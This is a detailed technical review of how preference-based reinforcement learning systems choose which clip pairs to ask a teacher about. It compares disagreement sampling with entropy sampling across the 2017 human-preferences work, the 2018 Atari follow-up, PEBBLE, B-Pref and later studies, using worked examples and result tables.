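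Single-predictor entropy, by contrast, still favors the pairs with the smallest predicted gap. Suppose that the members predict gaps of 6, 6 and −6 for one pair and 3, 3 and 3 for another. An entropy score based on the first member gives 0.02 bits for the first pair and 0.28 for the second, so it selects the second pair, even though all three members agree on it. Disagreement sampling selects the first. If the system averages the members' rewards before computing entropy, the gaps become 2 and 3, and entropy also selects the first pair.

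Gap variance can also rank a unanimous pair above a split one. A unanimous pair with gaps of 5, 15 and 25 has three times the gap variance of a split pair with gaps of 5, 5 and −5.

Assuming that the teacher sometimes answers at random does not change the ranking by variance or by mean-prediction entropy, because the adjustment for this noise pulls every probability towards 0.5 by the same proportion. With a 10% noise rate, the adjustment in imitation moves saturated probabilities to 0.05 and 0.95, which lowers the variance of a split pair to 0.18.

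An entropy filter like AERO's could discard every pair on which a saturated ensemble of three disagrees. A two-to-one split has a mean-prediction entropy of 0.64 nats, just above the 0.6 threshold. If the filter used that entropy, only unanimous pairs would remain, and the disagreement score could not rank them.

### When the predicted gaps are small

Early in training, the members may predict gaps close to zero for most pairs. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 there, so $p_i \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{d_i}{4}$, and with $\bar d$ for the average gap, the two scores become

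$$V \approx \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{16}, \qquad H(m) \approx 1 - 0.18\,\bar d^{\,2} \text{ bits}.$$

When every ensemble member predicts only a small gap between the two trajectories' returns, disagreement depends almost entirely on the spread of those gaps, and mean-prediction entropy depends almost entirely on their average. Entropy also barely changes in this range, falling less than 1% below its maximum at an average gap of 0.2. Entropy sampling is still not random, because the system ranks pairs by score and even a tiny difference determines their order.

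For example, suppose all three members predict a gap of 0.02 for one pair, but predict gaps of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 for another. The first pair has an entropy of 0.9999 bits and a variance of zero, and the second has an entropy of 0.993 bits and a variance of 0.003. Entropy sampling therefore sends the first pair to the teacher, while disagreement sampling sends the second.

How much the two selections overlap depends on where the small gaps come from. Suppose the members have learned nothing and their gaps are independent draws from one normal distribution centered on zero. The mean and variance of such draws are statistically independent, so a pair's rank on one score doesn't predict its rank on the other. If each score picks 100 pairs from a pool of 1,000, the selections will have about 10 pairs in common, as many as two random selections would. Both scores are ranking noise in this case, so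 neither is better than uniform sampling.

However, the gaps probably won't all have the same scale. Any network, even an untrained one, will usually give nearly identical rewards to two nearly identical clips, while the members' predictions can differ more on two very different clips. Mean-prediction entropy and single-predictor entropy would then both favor pairs of clips that look alike, while disagreement would favor pairs that look different. If so, early batches chosen by entropy would contain more comparisons that a person finds hard to judge.

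When gaps are small, most versions of disagreement also select the same pairs, because probability variance, gap variance and information gain are roughly fixed multiples of each other. Vote variance is different because it depends only on which segment each member favors, so gaps of 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01 get the maximum score. If the three votes are effectively coin flips, they will split on three quarters of the pairs, so about 750 pairs in a pool of 1,000 will tie for 100 places. If Christiano and colleagues computed their variance from votes, their early queries may have been close to a uniform sample.

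### How finely can three members rank the pairs?

When all members are saturated, the score depends only on how their votes split. Three members can produce only two scores, one for a unanimous vote and one for a split vote. Five can produce three, with variances of 0, 0.16 and 0.24, and ten can produce six. Mean-prediction entropy has the same number of levels in the same order, so replacing variance with entropy does not distinguish any more pairs.

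Three votes are also a small sample of all the reward models that training could have produced. If half of those models would favor each segment of a pair, three members drawn at random will still agree 25% of the time, and the pair will get a score of zero. If only 10% of the models would disagree with the rest, three members will split 27% of the time, and the pair will then get the same score as an evenly divided pair on which the members split. Ten members would all agree on an evenly divided pair only once in 512 draws.

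If the members are not saturated, their probabilities can take any value and ties are rare, but the order still depends partly on the random seeds.

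## Did disagreement help in the original MuJoCo and Atari experiments?

Disagreement did not reliably help. Christiano and colleagues compared disagreement sampling with uniform sampling on simulated robots and Atari games, and they report that disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They do not name a task on which it helped. They did not test entropy, so their experiments compare disagreement only with random choice.

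### The 2017 setup

The experiments cover seven Atari games and eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Six of the MuJoCo tasks involve robots: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah, Ant and Reacher (an arm that moves towards a target). The other two involve balancing a single pendulum and a double pendulum.

| | MuJoCo | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) | Advantage actor-critic (A2C) |
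| Segment length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps) | 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) |
| Reward model | Two layers of 64 units | Four convolutional layers that read the last four frames |
| Scripted answers per run when testing query selection | 700 | 5,500 |
| Answers about an untrained agent | 175 | 500 |
| Runs averaged | 5 | 3 |

TRPO and A2C are both policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise its expected reward. Christiano and colleagues chose this family because it copes well with a reward function that keeps changing. (Later researchers rebuilt the system with a newer member of the family and called it Preference PPO.)

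In both domains, three reward models trained on resampled answers scored ten candidate pairs for every query, and the system asked about the pairs where the models' predictions had the highest variance. The scripted teacher never answered at random, so in these tests the assumed 10% noise rate only limited how confident the predictions could become.

In the conference version, Christiano and colleagues specify that the candidate pairs came from the agent's latest behaviour. If the random queries came from there too, they already concentrated on states the agent had only just begun to visit. In that case, disagreement had to improve on a random choice of recent clips, which is harder than improving on a random choice from the whole of training.

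The selection rule probably made little difference to the first queries. A quarter of the MuJoCo answers concerned clips of an untrained agent, collected when the reward models had few or no answers to learn from. The variance among the models' predictions would then mostly reflect their random starting weights, so choosing by disagreement may have differed in practice from choosing at random for only 525 of the 700 answers. On Atari the early share is smaller, but the reward models trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so by the end of a run they no longer used the first 2,500.

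### What did the ablation compare?

An ablation study removes parts of a system to see how much each one contributes. Two of the six ablations concern query selection:

| Condition | Reward models | How the system picks queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Three | Disagreement |
| Random queries | Three | Uniform sampling |
| No ensemble | One | Uniform sampling |

The full method and the random-queries condition differ only in how they pick queries, so comparing them isolates the effect of disagreement sampling. Comparing random queries with "no ensemble" isolates the benefit of averaging three reward models. The full method differs from "no ensemble" in both ways, so a gap between them can't be attributed to disagreement sampling alone.

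Christiano and colleagues switched to random queries in the last condition because disagreement cannot be measured with a single model. Entropy needs only one preference predictor, so a single model with entropy sampling could have shown whether choosing queries helps without an ensemble, but they did not run that combination.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* presents its results as averaged learning curves, without a table of final scores. Its only written assessment of query selection is a remark in the method description that it "actually impairs performance" in some tasks. The paper doesn't specify which tasks, how many, or by how much.

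"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" discusses other ablations but does not comment on random queries, although a large and consistent benefit from disagreement would probably have deserved a mention. Collecting all the queries at the start of training worked poorly. On the robot tasks, the system would have needed significantly more comparisons to do as well with single frames as with clips, and learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from numerical scores. Asking throughout training and using clips of a second or two seem to have mattered more than which pairs the system picked.

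OpenAI's public announcement, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), left out the mixed result. It described the agent as asking about pairs "where it's most uncertain about which is better". That wording fits entropy better than disagreement, which ranks a pair last if all three models give it a probability of 0.5.

### Where could selection have made a difference?

On all eight MuJoCo tasks, the full method with 700 scripted answers nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward. This limits how much disagreement could have lowered the final results, because an agent trained with random queries would have had to clearly outperform one trained on the true reward to finish far ahead of the full method. This is possible, since the full method with 1,400 answers slightly outperformed the agent trained on the true reward. Disagreement could also have slowed learning without changing final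 performance.

No similar limit applies to how much disagreement can have helped, because random queries could have done much worse. An ablation with 350 answers, a budget that Christiano and colleagues used in their main experiments, would have been useful, since the choice of queries should matter more when there are fewer of them.

The Atari results vary more. With 3,300 scripted answers, the full method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Q\*bert, it eventually got near that level but learned more slowly. It never reached that level on Breakout or Space Invaders, though the agent often cleared the first level of Space Invaders. On Enduro, a racing game, the agent rarely passed another car by random exploration and made little progress with the scripted teacher.

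*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up, lists approximate scores for six of these games. The 2017 agent used disagreement sampling, and the 2018 agent used uniform sampling. All the preference labels came from scripts.

| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 answers | 2017 agent, 5,500 answers | 2018 agent, 3,400 answers | 2018 agent, 6,800 answers |
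|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The two columns for the 2017 agent show how sensitive the Atari ablation was. If disagreement sampling made each answer as useful as 1.67 randomly chosen ones, an agent with 3,300 selected answers would do as well as one with 5,500 random answers, and the ablation would show the difference between those two columns. The columns are identical for BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro and Pong, so even this considerable saving would not show up in the final scores for those games, though it would for Q\*bert and Seaquest. The table may hide smaller changes, because the scores are rounded and Christiano and colleagues mention reaching 50 on Breakout "with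 enough labels".

Enduro is a special case because, if the agent never passes a car, the candidate pool contains no clip of a pass for any selection rule to choose. Human teachers got better results on this game because they rewarded any progress towards passing.

Chance could also explain a mixed result. If disagreement had no effect on any task, the random-queries curve would still finish higher on about half of them. With five runs per condition on MuJoCo and three on Atari, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 0.63 and 0.82 times the run-to-run standard deviation, respectively. A difference therefore has to exceed roughly 1.3 standard deviations on MuJoCo, or 1.6 on Atari, to reach two standard errors. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation 80% of the time would take more than 60 runs per condition. The ablation had enough runs to detect a large effect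 on a particular game, but too few to tell reliably which of the fifteen tasks disagreement slightly helps and which it slightly harms.

### Was it the variance of votes or of probabilities?

Christiano and colleagues write that each reward model predicts "which segment will be preferred", and that the system selects the pairs whose predictions vary most across the models. These predictions could be votes for one segment or the other, which is the literal reading, or Bradley-Terry probabilities, since they use "prediction" in that sense elsewhere. The appendix refers only to "maximum variance between the different predictors", which fits both readings.

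If disagreement were measured by votes, all the pairs on which the three models split would tie. If these pairs made up more than a tenth of the pool, the method would sample uniformly from them. A small difference from random queries would then be unsurprising, and it would provide little evidence about the variance of probabilities that B-Pref later tested.

If the variance is of probabilities, the scale of the rewards also matters. The system rescales each model's rewards before averaging them for the policy, to a standard deviation of 1 per step on MuJoCo and 0.05 on Atari. Christiano and colleagues do not specify whether query selection uses the rewards before or after rescaling. If it uses the rescaled rewards, the typical difference in total reward between two 25-step Atari clips ranges from about 0.35, when rewards vary independently from step to step, to 1.8, when they are constant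 within a clip. For 15-step MuJoCo clips, the range is about 5.5 to 21.

The probabilities would then stay in the middle range on Atari, so disagreement would depend on the size of the predicted gaps. On MuJoCo they would reach the extremes, and disagreement would come close to counting votes. The same formula would therefore select different kinds of pairs in the two domains. If selection uses the rewards before rescaling, the size of the gaps depends on how far apart training pushed the rewards. Christiano and colleagues limited this by adjusting the regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, to keep the loss on held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

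### Why did the 2018 Atari system go back to random queries?

Ibarz and colleagues combined preferences with recordings of an expert playing nine Atari games. They replaced A2C with a version of deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. They trained a single reward model and picked every clip uniformly at random.

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" says that clips would ideally be chosen by the reward model's uncertainty, but that the ensemble estimates from 2017 "did not improve on uniform sampling" and slowed down the updates to the reward model. In each of its 500 training rounds, the agent took 100,000 steps and the reward model then trained on 6,250 batches of 16 comparisons, or 100,000 comparisons with repeats. Training three reward models would require 300,000 comparisons per round,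 in addition to scoring a pool of candidate clips.

PEBBLE later cites Ibarz and colleagues for finding no extra gain from this kind of selection. Their wording supports the citation, but they report the finding in half a sentence. They give no scores for the ensemble version and don't say which games they tried, how many runs they did, or whether the agent had demonstrations at the time. Their appendix of unsuccessful ideas describes seven attempts, but not this one. The remark is useful as testimony because the team included three of the 2017 researchers (Jan Leike, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei) and had a practical reason to want better queries. It is weak evidence about the size of any effect, and they don't repeat the 2017 claim that selecting by disagreement can do harm.

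The scores in the table above cannot show whether disagreement helped. The 2018 agent beats the 2017 agent on Breakout and Enduro and falls well behind on BeamRider, but the two differ in learning algorithm, number of reward models and number of answers as well as in how they picked queries. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences in scores to the learning algorithm. Such comparisons are also noisy, since in Ibarz and colleagues' own columns the agent with twice as many answers scored lower on BeamRider and Q\*bert.

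An independent programmer also reported a negative result from *learning from human preferences*, an open-source reproduction of the 2017 system. The reproduction includes a simple task with a moving dot, Pong with a scripted teacher, and Enduro with a human one. In early experiments, training seemed more likely to succeed with random clips than with clips chosen by ensemble variance, so the programmer used a single reward model. The documentation gives no success rates. The reproduction also left out the assumption of random answers and asked for preferences at a constant rate, while the original system asked less often over time. The programmer lists the cause of the poor result as an open question, suggesting that the variance might be a bad estimate of uncertainty or that asking about the most uncertain clips might be a bad idea in itself.

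Neither follow-up reports a test of entropy, although both used a single reward model and could have computed the entropy of its predictions without training more models. Entropy sampling might have run into difficulty in Enduro, where points accumulate continuously with the car's speed. Two very similar clips can differ by a single point, and the script then labels one of them better. Ibarz and colleagues found that their reward model did not learn these fine distinctions. Its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value, even though it learned about important events such as crashes and the agent played well. Entropy sampling would pick pairs that the model scores as nearly equal, so it could have used many of its queries on distinctions that this agent did not need.

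## What did PEBBLE and B-Pref find when they tested both criteria?

PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) reported that disagreement sampling and entropy sampling both beat uniform sampling on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot that learns to walk, but that neither helped on two easier robots. Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Quadruped again later that year in B-Pref. Neither PEBBLE nor B-Pref says which criterion is better. Three of the four people who wrote B-Pref also wrote PEBBLE, so the second test isn't an independent replication.

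### How PEBBLE trains an agent

PEBBLE learns its reward from comparisons much as the 2017 system does, with an ensemble of three networks. Its larger changes are to how the agent learns, and these affect which clips PEBBLE can choose from.

Before the teacher answers any queries, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes. During this period it earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

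$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^k \rVert.$$

Here $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of state $s$ among the states the agent has stored, so the reward is larger for states further from those the agent has already visited. Lee and colleagues describe this as maximising "state entropy", which measures how widely the agent's states are spread. This differs from the entropy of a predicted preference and is not used to score pairs.

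Exploration improves the early queries however the system picks them. An untrained agent moves at random, so a teacher can't convey much by choosing between two of its clips. After exploration, even a randomly chosen pair may show the robot upright in one clip and on its back in the other.

PEBBLE trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that earlier versions of the policy took. On Quadruped with 1,400 queries, relabelling this old experience with each new reward model improved performance significantly, and adding exploration improved it further.

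The system asks its queries in sessions, 20,000 steps apart on the locomotion tasks. With a budget of 1,400 queries, it had ten sessions of 140 on Cheetah (a running robot) and Walker (a two-legged one), and twenty sessions of 70 on Quadruped. Both scores depend on the current reward models, so the system could update the scores twice as many times on Quadruped before the budget ran out. This schedule may explain some of the difference between tasks.

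### On which tasks did the scores help?

Lee and colleagues tested query selection by changing only PEBBLE's sampling method. They ran each method ten times, with a scripted teacher that made no errors.

| Tasks | Measure | Disagreement and entropy compared with uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruped | True return | Both better |
| Walker, Cheetah | True return | No extra gain |
| Drawer Close, Window Open (Meta-world) | Success rate | Little difference |
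| The other Meta-world tasks | Success rate | Generally better |

The results are learning curves with a band of one standard deviation, and the text gives no final scores. The word "generally" in the last row comes from the source, so there may be exceptions.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores help on complex tasks but add nothing on relatively simple ones. The results fit this pattern, but among the walking and running robots, the conclusion rests on one complex task and two simple ones, Walker and Cheetah. On the simple tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 queries already performed as well as an agent trained with SAC on the true reward, so better queries could have sped up learning but could hardly have improved the final result. The main experiments also used 700 and 400 queries. Comparing the sampling methods at 400 would have been a harder test of whether the scores never help on Walker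 and Cheetah or are just unnecessary when there are many answers.

The main Meta-world experiments used many more queries, with 2,500 to 10,000 on four tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 on Sweep Into and Drawer Open. At three to five seconds per answer, 50,000 queries would take a person 42 to 69 hours, so a selection criterion that reduced the number by a fifth would save more than a working day. At 128 queries per session, 50,000 queries take about 390 sessions, so each batch is about 0.3% of the total, compared with 10% on Walker.

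None of these comparisons involved human teachers. In separate experiments, the researchers themselves taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 queries and Quadruped to wave a front leg with 200. PEBBLE's default was entropy sampling, but they did not repeat these experiments with another sampling method. The backflip in the 2017 study took 900 queries, and these experiments don't show how much of the reduction to 50 came from choosing better queries.

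### Did entropy sampling explain PEBBLE's lead over the older method?

The main result in the PEBBLE paper is a comparison with Preference PPO, a reimplementation of the 2017 method. Preference PPO trains the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a successor to TRPO, and picks queries by disagreement. On the locomotion tasks, it received up to 2,100 queries but didn't match PPO trained on the true reward. With 1,400 queries, PEBBLE, which uses SAC, matched SAC trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also outperformed Preference PPO on all six Meta-world tasks.

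PEBBLE differed from this baseline in three ways: it explored before the first query, learned off-policy, and used entropy sampling. The main comparison therefore can't show how much the choice of score contributed, although other results suggest that it contributed little:

- On Walker and Cheetah, PEBBLE gained nothing from entropy sampling over uniform sampling, so the score is unlikely to explain its lead there.
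- When Lee and colleagues added exploration to Preference PPO, it improved on Quadruped and Walker. Exploration therefore accounts for some of the original difference.
- In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues gave both algorithms exploration and disagreement sampling. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, with especially large gains on the robot-arm tasks.

The last result is the most useful because both algorithms use the same score, so the score can't explain the lead that remains. That lead most likely comes from off-policy learning with relabelling. However, B-Pref doesn't repeat the original experiment exactly. It uses longer segments on Meta-world and different budgets, and Lee and colleagues tuned each algorithm's settings separately for every task.

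### Six scripted teachers

B-Pref replaces the single perfect teacher with six scripted teachers. One, called Oracle, is perfect, and each of the other five differs from it in one respect, so an experimenter can see which kinds of imperfection hurt learning.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the segment with the larger total reward |
| Stoc | Samples its answer from the Bradley-Terry probability, computed from the true rewards |
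| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but gives the opposite answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both segments earn too little |
| Equal | Reports a tie if the two totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives later steps more weight, with each earlier step counting 10% less than the next |

Myopic imitates a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. In a 50-step segment, the last seven steps carry just over half the weight.

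Skip and Equal need a threshold for "too little" and "close". A fixed number would not suit every task, because rewards have different scales, so Lee and colleagues tie the threshold to the agent's current performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}},$$

where $H$ is the length of a segment, $T$ the length of an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ the average return of the current policy. The last two factors together give the reward that the agent now earns in a typical clip, and the threshold is a tenth of that. If an agent earns 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a typical 50-step clip earns 30, and the threshold is 3. Equal would then report a tie between clips that earn 29 and 31, but would pick the better of two clips that earn 29 and 35. Skip would decline to compare two clips that both earn less than 3.

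Lee and colleagues score each agent by dividing its true return by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a normalised return of 1 means that the agent learning from comparisons did equally well. They summarise ten runs with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. This keeps one lucky run from deciding a comparison, but it also hides rare failures, such as a sampling method that produces a useless agent in one run out of ten.

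Both algorithms did fairly well with teachers whose answers were correct and often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers. Lee and colleagues tried to protect the reward model from wrong answers by softening every answer from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. The 2017 system had allowed for random answers in a similar way. On Walker with the Mistake teacher, softening the answers made only a marginal difference.

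B-Pref's chart shows that agents on Quadruped learned more from the Equal and Skip teachers than from Oracle. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), which proposes a different way to train the reward model, lists normalised returns for PEBBLE with the same kinds of teacher, with the spread in brackets. It calls Stoc "Noisy".

| Teacher | Quadruped, 2,000 queries | Cheetah, 1,000 queries |
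|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.94 (0.15) | 0.87 (0.18) |
| Equal | 1.1 (0.26) | 0.91 (0.20) |
| Skip | 1.0 (0.16) | 0.89 (0.17) |
| Myopic | 0.93 (0.13) | 0.87 (0.16) |
| Mistake | 0.55 (0.19) | 0.82 (0.18) |
| Stoc | 0.56 (0.19) | 0.82 (0.18) |

Wrong answers lowered scores by nearly 0.4 on Quadruped but only 0.05 on Cheetah, even though the Cheetah agents had half as many queries. Equal scores higher than Oracle on both robots, as in B-Pref, but the differences of 0.16 and 0.04 are smaller than the spread of Equal's results. The table gives an idea of how much results vary on the robot that B-Pref uses to compare sampling methods, though it doesn't compare those methods itself.

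### Six ways to choose queries

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested the disagreement and entropy scores again, along with uniform sampling and three new methods. They used PEBBLE on Quadruped, with budgets of 2,000 and 1,000 queries. B-Pref also includes Walker and two Meta-world tasks, but they didn't compare the sampling methods on those. The scores were therefore retested only on a robot where they had already worked, and not on the tasks where they had failed to help.

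The new methods try to avoid asking for several versions of the same comparison:

- Coverage sampling ignores the reward model. It joins all the states of both segments into one long list of numbers, so that each candidate pair becomes a point in space. It then picks pairs one after another, aiming to leave no candidate far from its nearest selected pair.
- Disagreement with coverage first keeps the pairs on which the ensemble disagrees most, more of them than it needs. It then applies coverage sampling to that shortlist.
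- Entropy with coverage does the same with a shortlist chosen by entropy.

Disagreement and entropy did better than the other methods. The coverage-based methods did not improve on uniform sampling, and they made selection slower. Lee and colleagues refer to coverage-based "schemes" in the plural, so this finding seems to include the two hybrids. If so, adding diversity removed the benefit of the uncertainty score, perhaps because the second stage replaced some of the most uncertain pairs with less uncertain but more unusual ones.

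We can't yet conclude that variety doesn't matter, because this measure of variety is crude. It depends on the order of the segments, so a clip of walking paired with a clip of falling counts as far from the same pair in reverse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this but expect little harm, since the pool will rarely contain the same two segments in both orders. However, the problem also affects pairs that are merely similar, which are much more common. If one pair shows a walk and then a fall, and another shows a different fall and then a different walk, coverage sampling may select both as though they were unrelated. The measure also weights every part of the state equally, including joint movements that don't affect the reward.

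B-Pref's baseline may also be easier to beat than the 2017 baseline. It samples pairs uniformly from all of the agent's stored experience, so some of its queries cover behaviour that the agent has since abandoned, while the 2017 random queries may have come only from the agent's latest behaviour.

B-Pref used larger batches on Quadruped than the 70 queries per session in the PEBBLE test. It held ten sessions, 30,000 steps apart, at both budgets, so each session had 200 queries at the higher budget and 100 at the lower. Both scores still beat uniform sampling, so their advantage on Quadruped doesn't seem to depend on very small batches.

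Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of the queries. Keeping the total number fixed, they tried starting with double the usual batch and shrinking it over time, and starting with half and increasing it. Neither schedule made a big difference in most environments. Any benefit from saving queries for later, when the reward models have been trained on more preferences and their scores are more informative, was too small to notice or was offset by having a worse reward model early on.

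### Why did more ties go with higher returns?

The Equal teacher reports near-ties, so they can be counted. Lee and colleagues trained agents on Quadruped with 2,000 queries and recorded the fraction of answers that were ties under each sampling method. The uncertainty-based methods produced more ties than the others, but their agents achieved higher returns.

This is surprising if a tie is a wasted query. Lee and colleagues suggest that highly uncertain queries give the reward model significant information. They don't test this further, but we can see from the loss function how a tie can be informative. When a member predicts a probability $P$ that the first segment is better, the slope of the loss with respect to the predicted gap is $P$ minus the teacher's answer. That answer is 1 or 0 for a definite choice and 0.5 for a tie.

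Suppose that three members predict gaps of 2, 2 and −2 for two clips that are almost equally good. Their probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.12. A tie is the more accurate answer for this pair, and it gives slopes of 0.38, 0.38 and −0.38, so training pulls all three predictions towards zero, close to the true gap. If the first clip is better by a tiny amount, Oracle picks it, and the slopes are −0.12, −0.12 and −0.88. Training then corrects the sign of the third prediction but moves the first two even further from the true gap.

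Entropy sampling may select a pair because one predictor already gives it a gap of zero. If the pair is then labeled a tie, the loss has zero slope for that predictor, which learns nothing new from the label. The other members may still learn from it if their predictions differ. By this reasoning, ties should be more useful to disagreement sampling than to single-predictor entropy sampling, the version that B-Pref describes. Entropy sampling also did well, which suggests either that the other members learned from its ties or that its benefit came mainly from the queries that were not ties.

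This may also help explain why Equal was a better teacher than Oracle on Quadruped. Lee and colleagues used disagreement sampling throughout that comparison. If it selected many near-ties, Oracle's definite answers would have taught the reward model to exaggerate many small differences. Equal's advantage should then be smaller under uniform sampling, which selects fewer near-ties.

Higher returns could also cause more ties, because the threshold for a tie rises with the agent's performance. For a 50-step clip, the threshold is 2 if the agent earns 400 per episode and 4 if it earns 800. A sampling method that trains a better agent for reasons unrelated to ties will receive more ties later in training, unless the reward gaps between the selected clips grow just as quickly. One could separate the two effects by counting ties with the same fixed threshold for every method, or by comparing the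 methods in the first session, before their agents diverge.

Both scores worked on this robot despite a high proportion of near-ties. This result depends on a teacher that recognises ties, however. A person who must choose between two nearly identical clips answers much less reliably.

### Disagreement against entropy, teacher by teacher

The six teachers should not all affect the two scores equally. Mistake gives the wrong answer to 10% of queries no matter which pairs it sees, so all sampling methods receive the same share of errors. With Stoc, the share depends on the pairs:

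| True reward gap | Chance that Stoc picks the worse segment |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |

Selecting close calls therefore makes Stoc's labels less accurate. This could hurt single-predictor entropy sampling the most once its predictions are good enough to identify the close calls. It would hurt disagreement sampling less if the ensemble members disagreed mainly about pairs with larger reward gaps.

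Skip could also put entropy sampling at a disadvantage. Two clips of the robot lying on the ground both earn almost no reward, so a trained reward model will predict nearly equal totals for them. The pair therefore has high entropy, but Skip will decline to judge it. B-Pref's pseudocode makes a fixed number of queries per session and has no step for replacing a declined one, so the query appears to be lost. With Oracle and Myopic, there is no similar reason to expect one score to do better than the other.

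Lee and colleagues plot the results of the sampling comparison with intervals, but in their discussion they group disagreement and entropy together as "uncertainty-based" sampling and compare that group with the rest. They don't name a teacher with which one score beat the other, and neither the PEBBLE paper nor the B-Pref paper includes a table of returns by sampling method. Their written findings therefore support both scores over uniform sampling on Quadruped, but not a ranking of the two.

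Ten runs per method could have revealed only a fairly large difference. The standard error of the difference between two averages of ten runs is about 0.45 times the run-to-run standard deviation. If the spreads in the 2024 table are standard deviations and apply here too, disagreement and entropy would have to differ by about 0.13 in normalised return to be two standard errors apart with Oracle, by 0.17 with Mistake or Stoc, and by 0.23 with Equal. To detect a difference of 0.05 with Oracle 80% of the time would take about 140 runs per method. (These figures are for ordinary averages, so they are only a rough guide to the interquartile mean.)

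B-Pref computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which redraws the runs with replacement many times, recomputes the summary each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If two methods' intervals don't overlap, the difference is probably real, but it may be real even if they do. Two equally wide 95% intervals separate only when the averages differ by about 3.9 times the standard error of a single average, while a direct test of the difference requires about 2.8 times.

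Several later papers chose disagreement over entropy. *SURF* (2022), a method that adds unlabelled pairs to reward learning, uses disagreement in all its experiments, including those with PEBBLE as the baseline. *On The Sample Complexity Bounds In Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2025) runs B-Pref's code with disagreement sampling on Walker and Door Open, and describes this as a standard approach. The original PEBBLE paper used entropy sampling by default, so a baseline called PEBBLE may select its queries differently from the original algorithm.

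PEBBLE found no benefit from either disagreement or entropy on Walker, but its comparison used 1,400 labels. The 2025 experiment allows only 100 on the same robot, and the PEBBLE comparison doesn't show whether the choice of queries matters with so few labels.

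## Do later studies with other tasks and algorithms find the same?

Later studies only partly agree with B-Pref. Shin and colleagues found that disagreement sampling beat uniform sampling on most of their datasets, but *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found no average benefit from disagreement sampling on robot-arm tasks. *LEMUR* reports a modest gain from entropy sampling on one simulated robot.

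None of these three studies tests disagreement and plain entropy side by side. The closest is the comparison of disagreement with information gain by Shin and colleagues. (Three studies are not everything published since 2021, so other direct comparisons may exist.)

| Study | Tasks | Answers per run | Runs | Score | Result against uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | 16 recorded datasets | 10 or 15 in the mazes, 200 on Halfcheetah | 3 | Vote variance, seven members | Higher on 14, lower on 2 |
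| Shin and colleagues | The same 16 | The same | 3 | Information gain, seven members | Higher on 10, lower on 6 |
| Yang and colleagues | 7 Meta-World tasks | 10 | 5 | Disagreement between reward models | Higher on 3, lower on 4 |
| *LEMUR* | A two-objective version of Cheetah | Apparently 300 per teacher | 5 | Entropy, probably of a single predictor | Slightly higher |

### Choosing queries from recordings

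The first two studies use offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the environment during training. The system makes all its queries about clips from these recordings and fits the reward model to the answers. It then labels every recorded step with a predicted reward and trains the policy on the labeled recordings. The candidate clips therefore stay the same throughout, whereas PEBBLE's agent keeps producing new ones.

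Shin and colleagues used a scripted teacher that made no errors. In the two mazes, where a ball has to reach a target, the system started with five random queries and then added one per round. On Halfcheetah, a running robot, it started with 50 and added ten per round. The table shows the five tasks they focus on. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches a random policy.

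| Task | Uniform sampling | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Halfcheetah, random recordings | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| Flow Merge (motorway traffic) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Kitchen-Complete (robot arm) | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

They conclude that disagreement "outperforms the random baseline for all 5 tasks", but their scores contradict this, since uniform sampling did best on Flow Merge. Disagreement still won on 14 of all 16 datasets, which would happen only about 0.2% of the time if each result were an independent coin flip. However, the datasets aren't independent, because many record the same two robots. Three of the 14 leads are also smaller than one point.

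Single runs also had a large influence on the averages. Shin and colleagues recalculated most of the scores with the interquartile mean, which for three runs gives the middle one two thirds of the weight. Disagreement's lead over uniform sampling fell from 14.8 points to 0.8 on Maze2D-Medium and from 17.6 to 2.3 on Halfcheetah, but grew to 63 points on Kitchen-Complete, where disagreement also overtook information gain. Disagreement beat uniform sampling on all 15 recalculated datasets, which exclude Flow Merge. These results make a small benefit from disagreement more believable, but not the large benefits in the table of averages.

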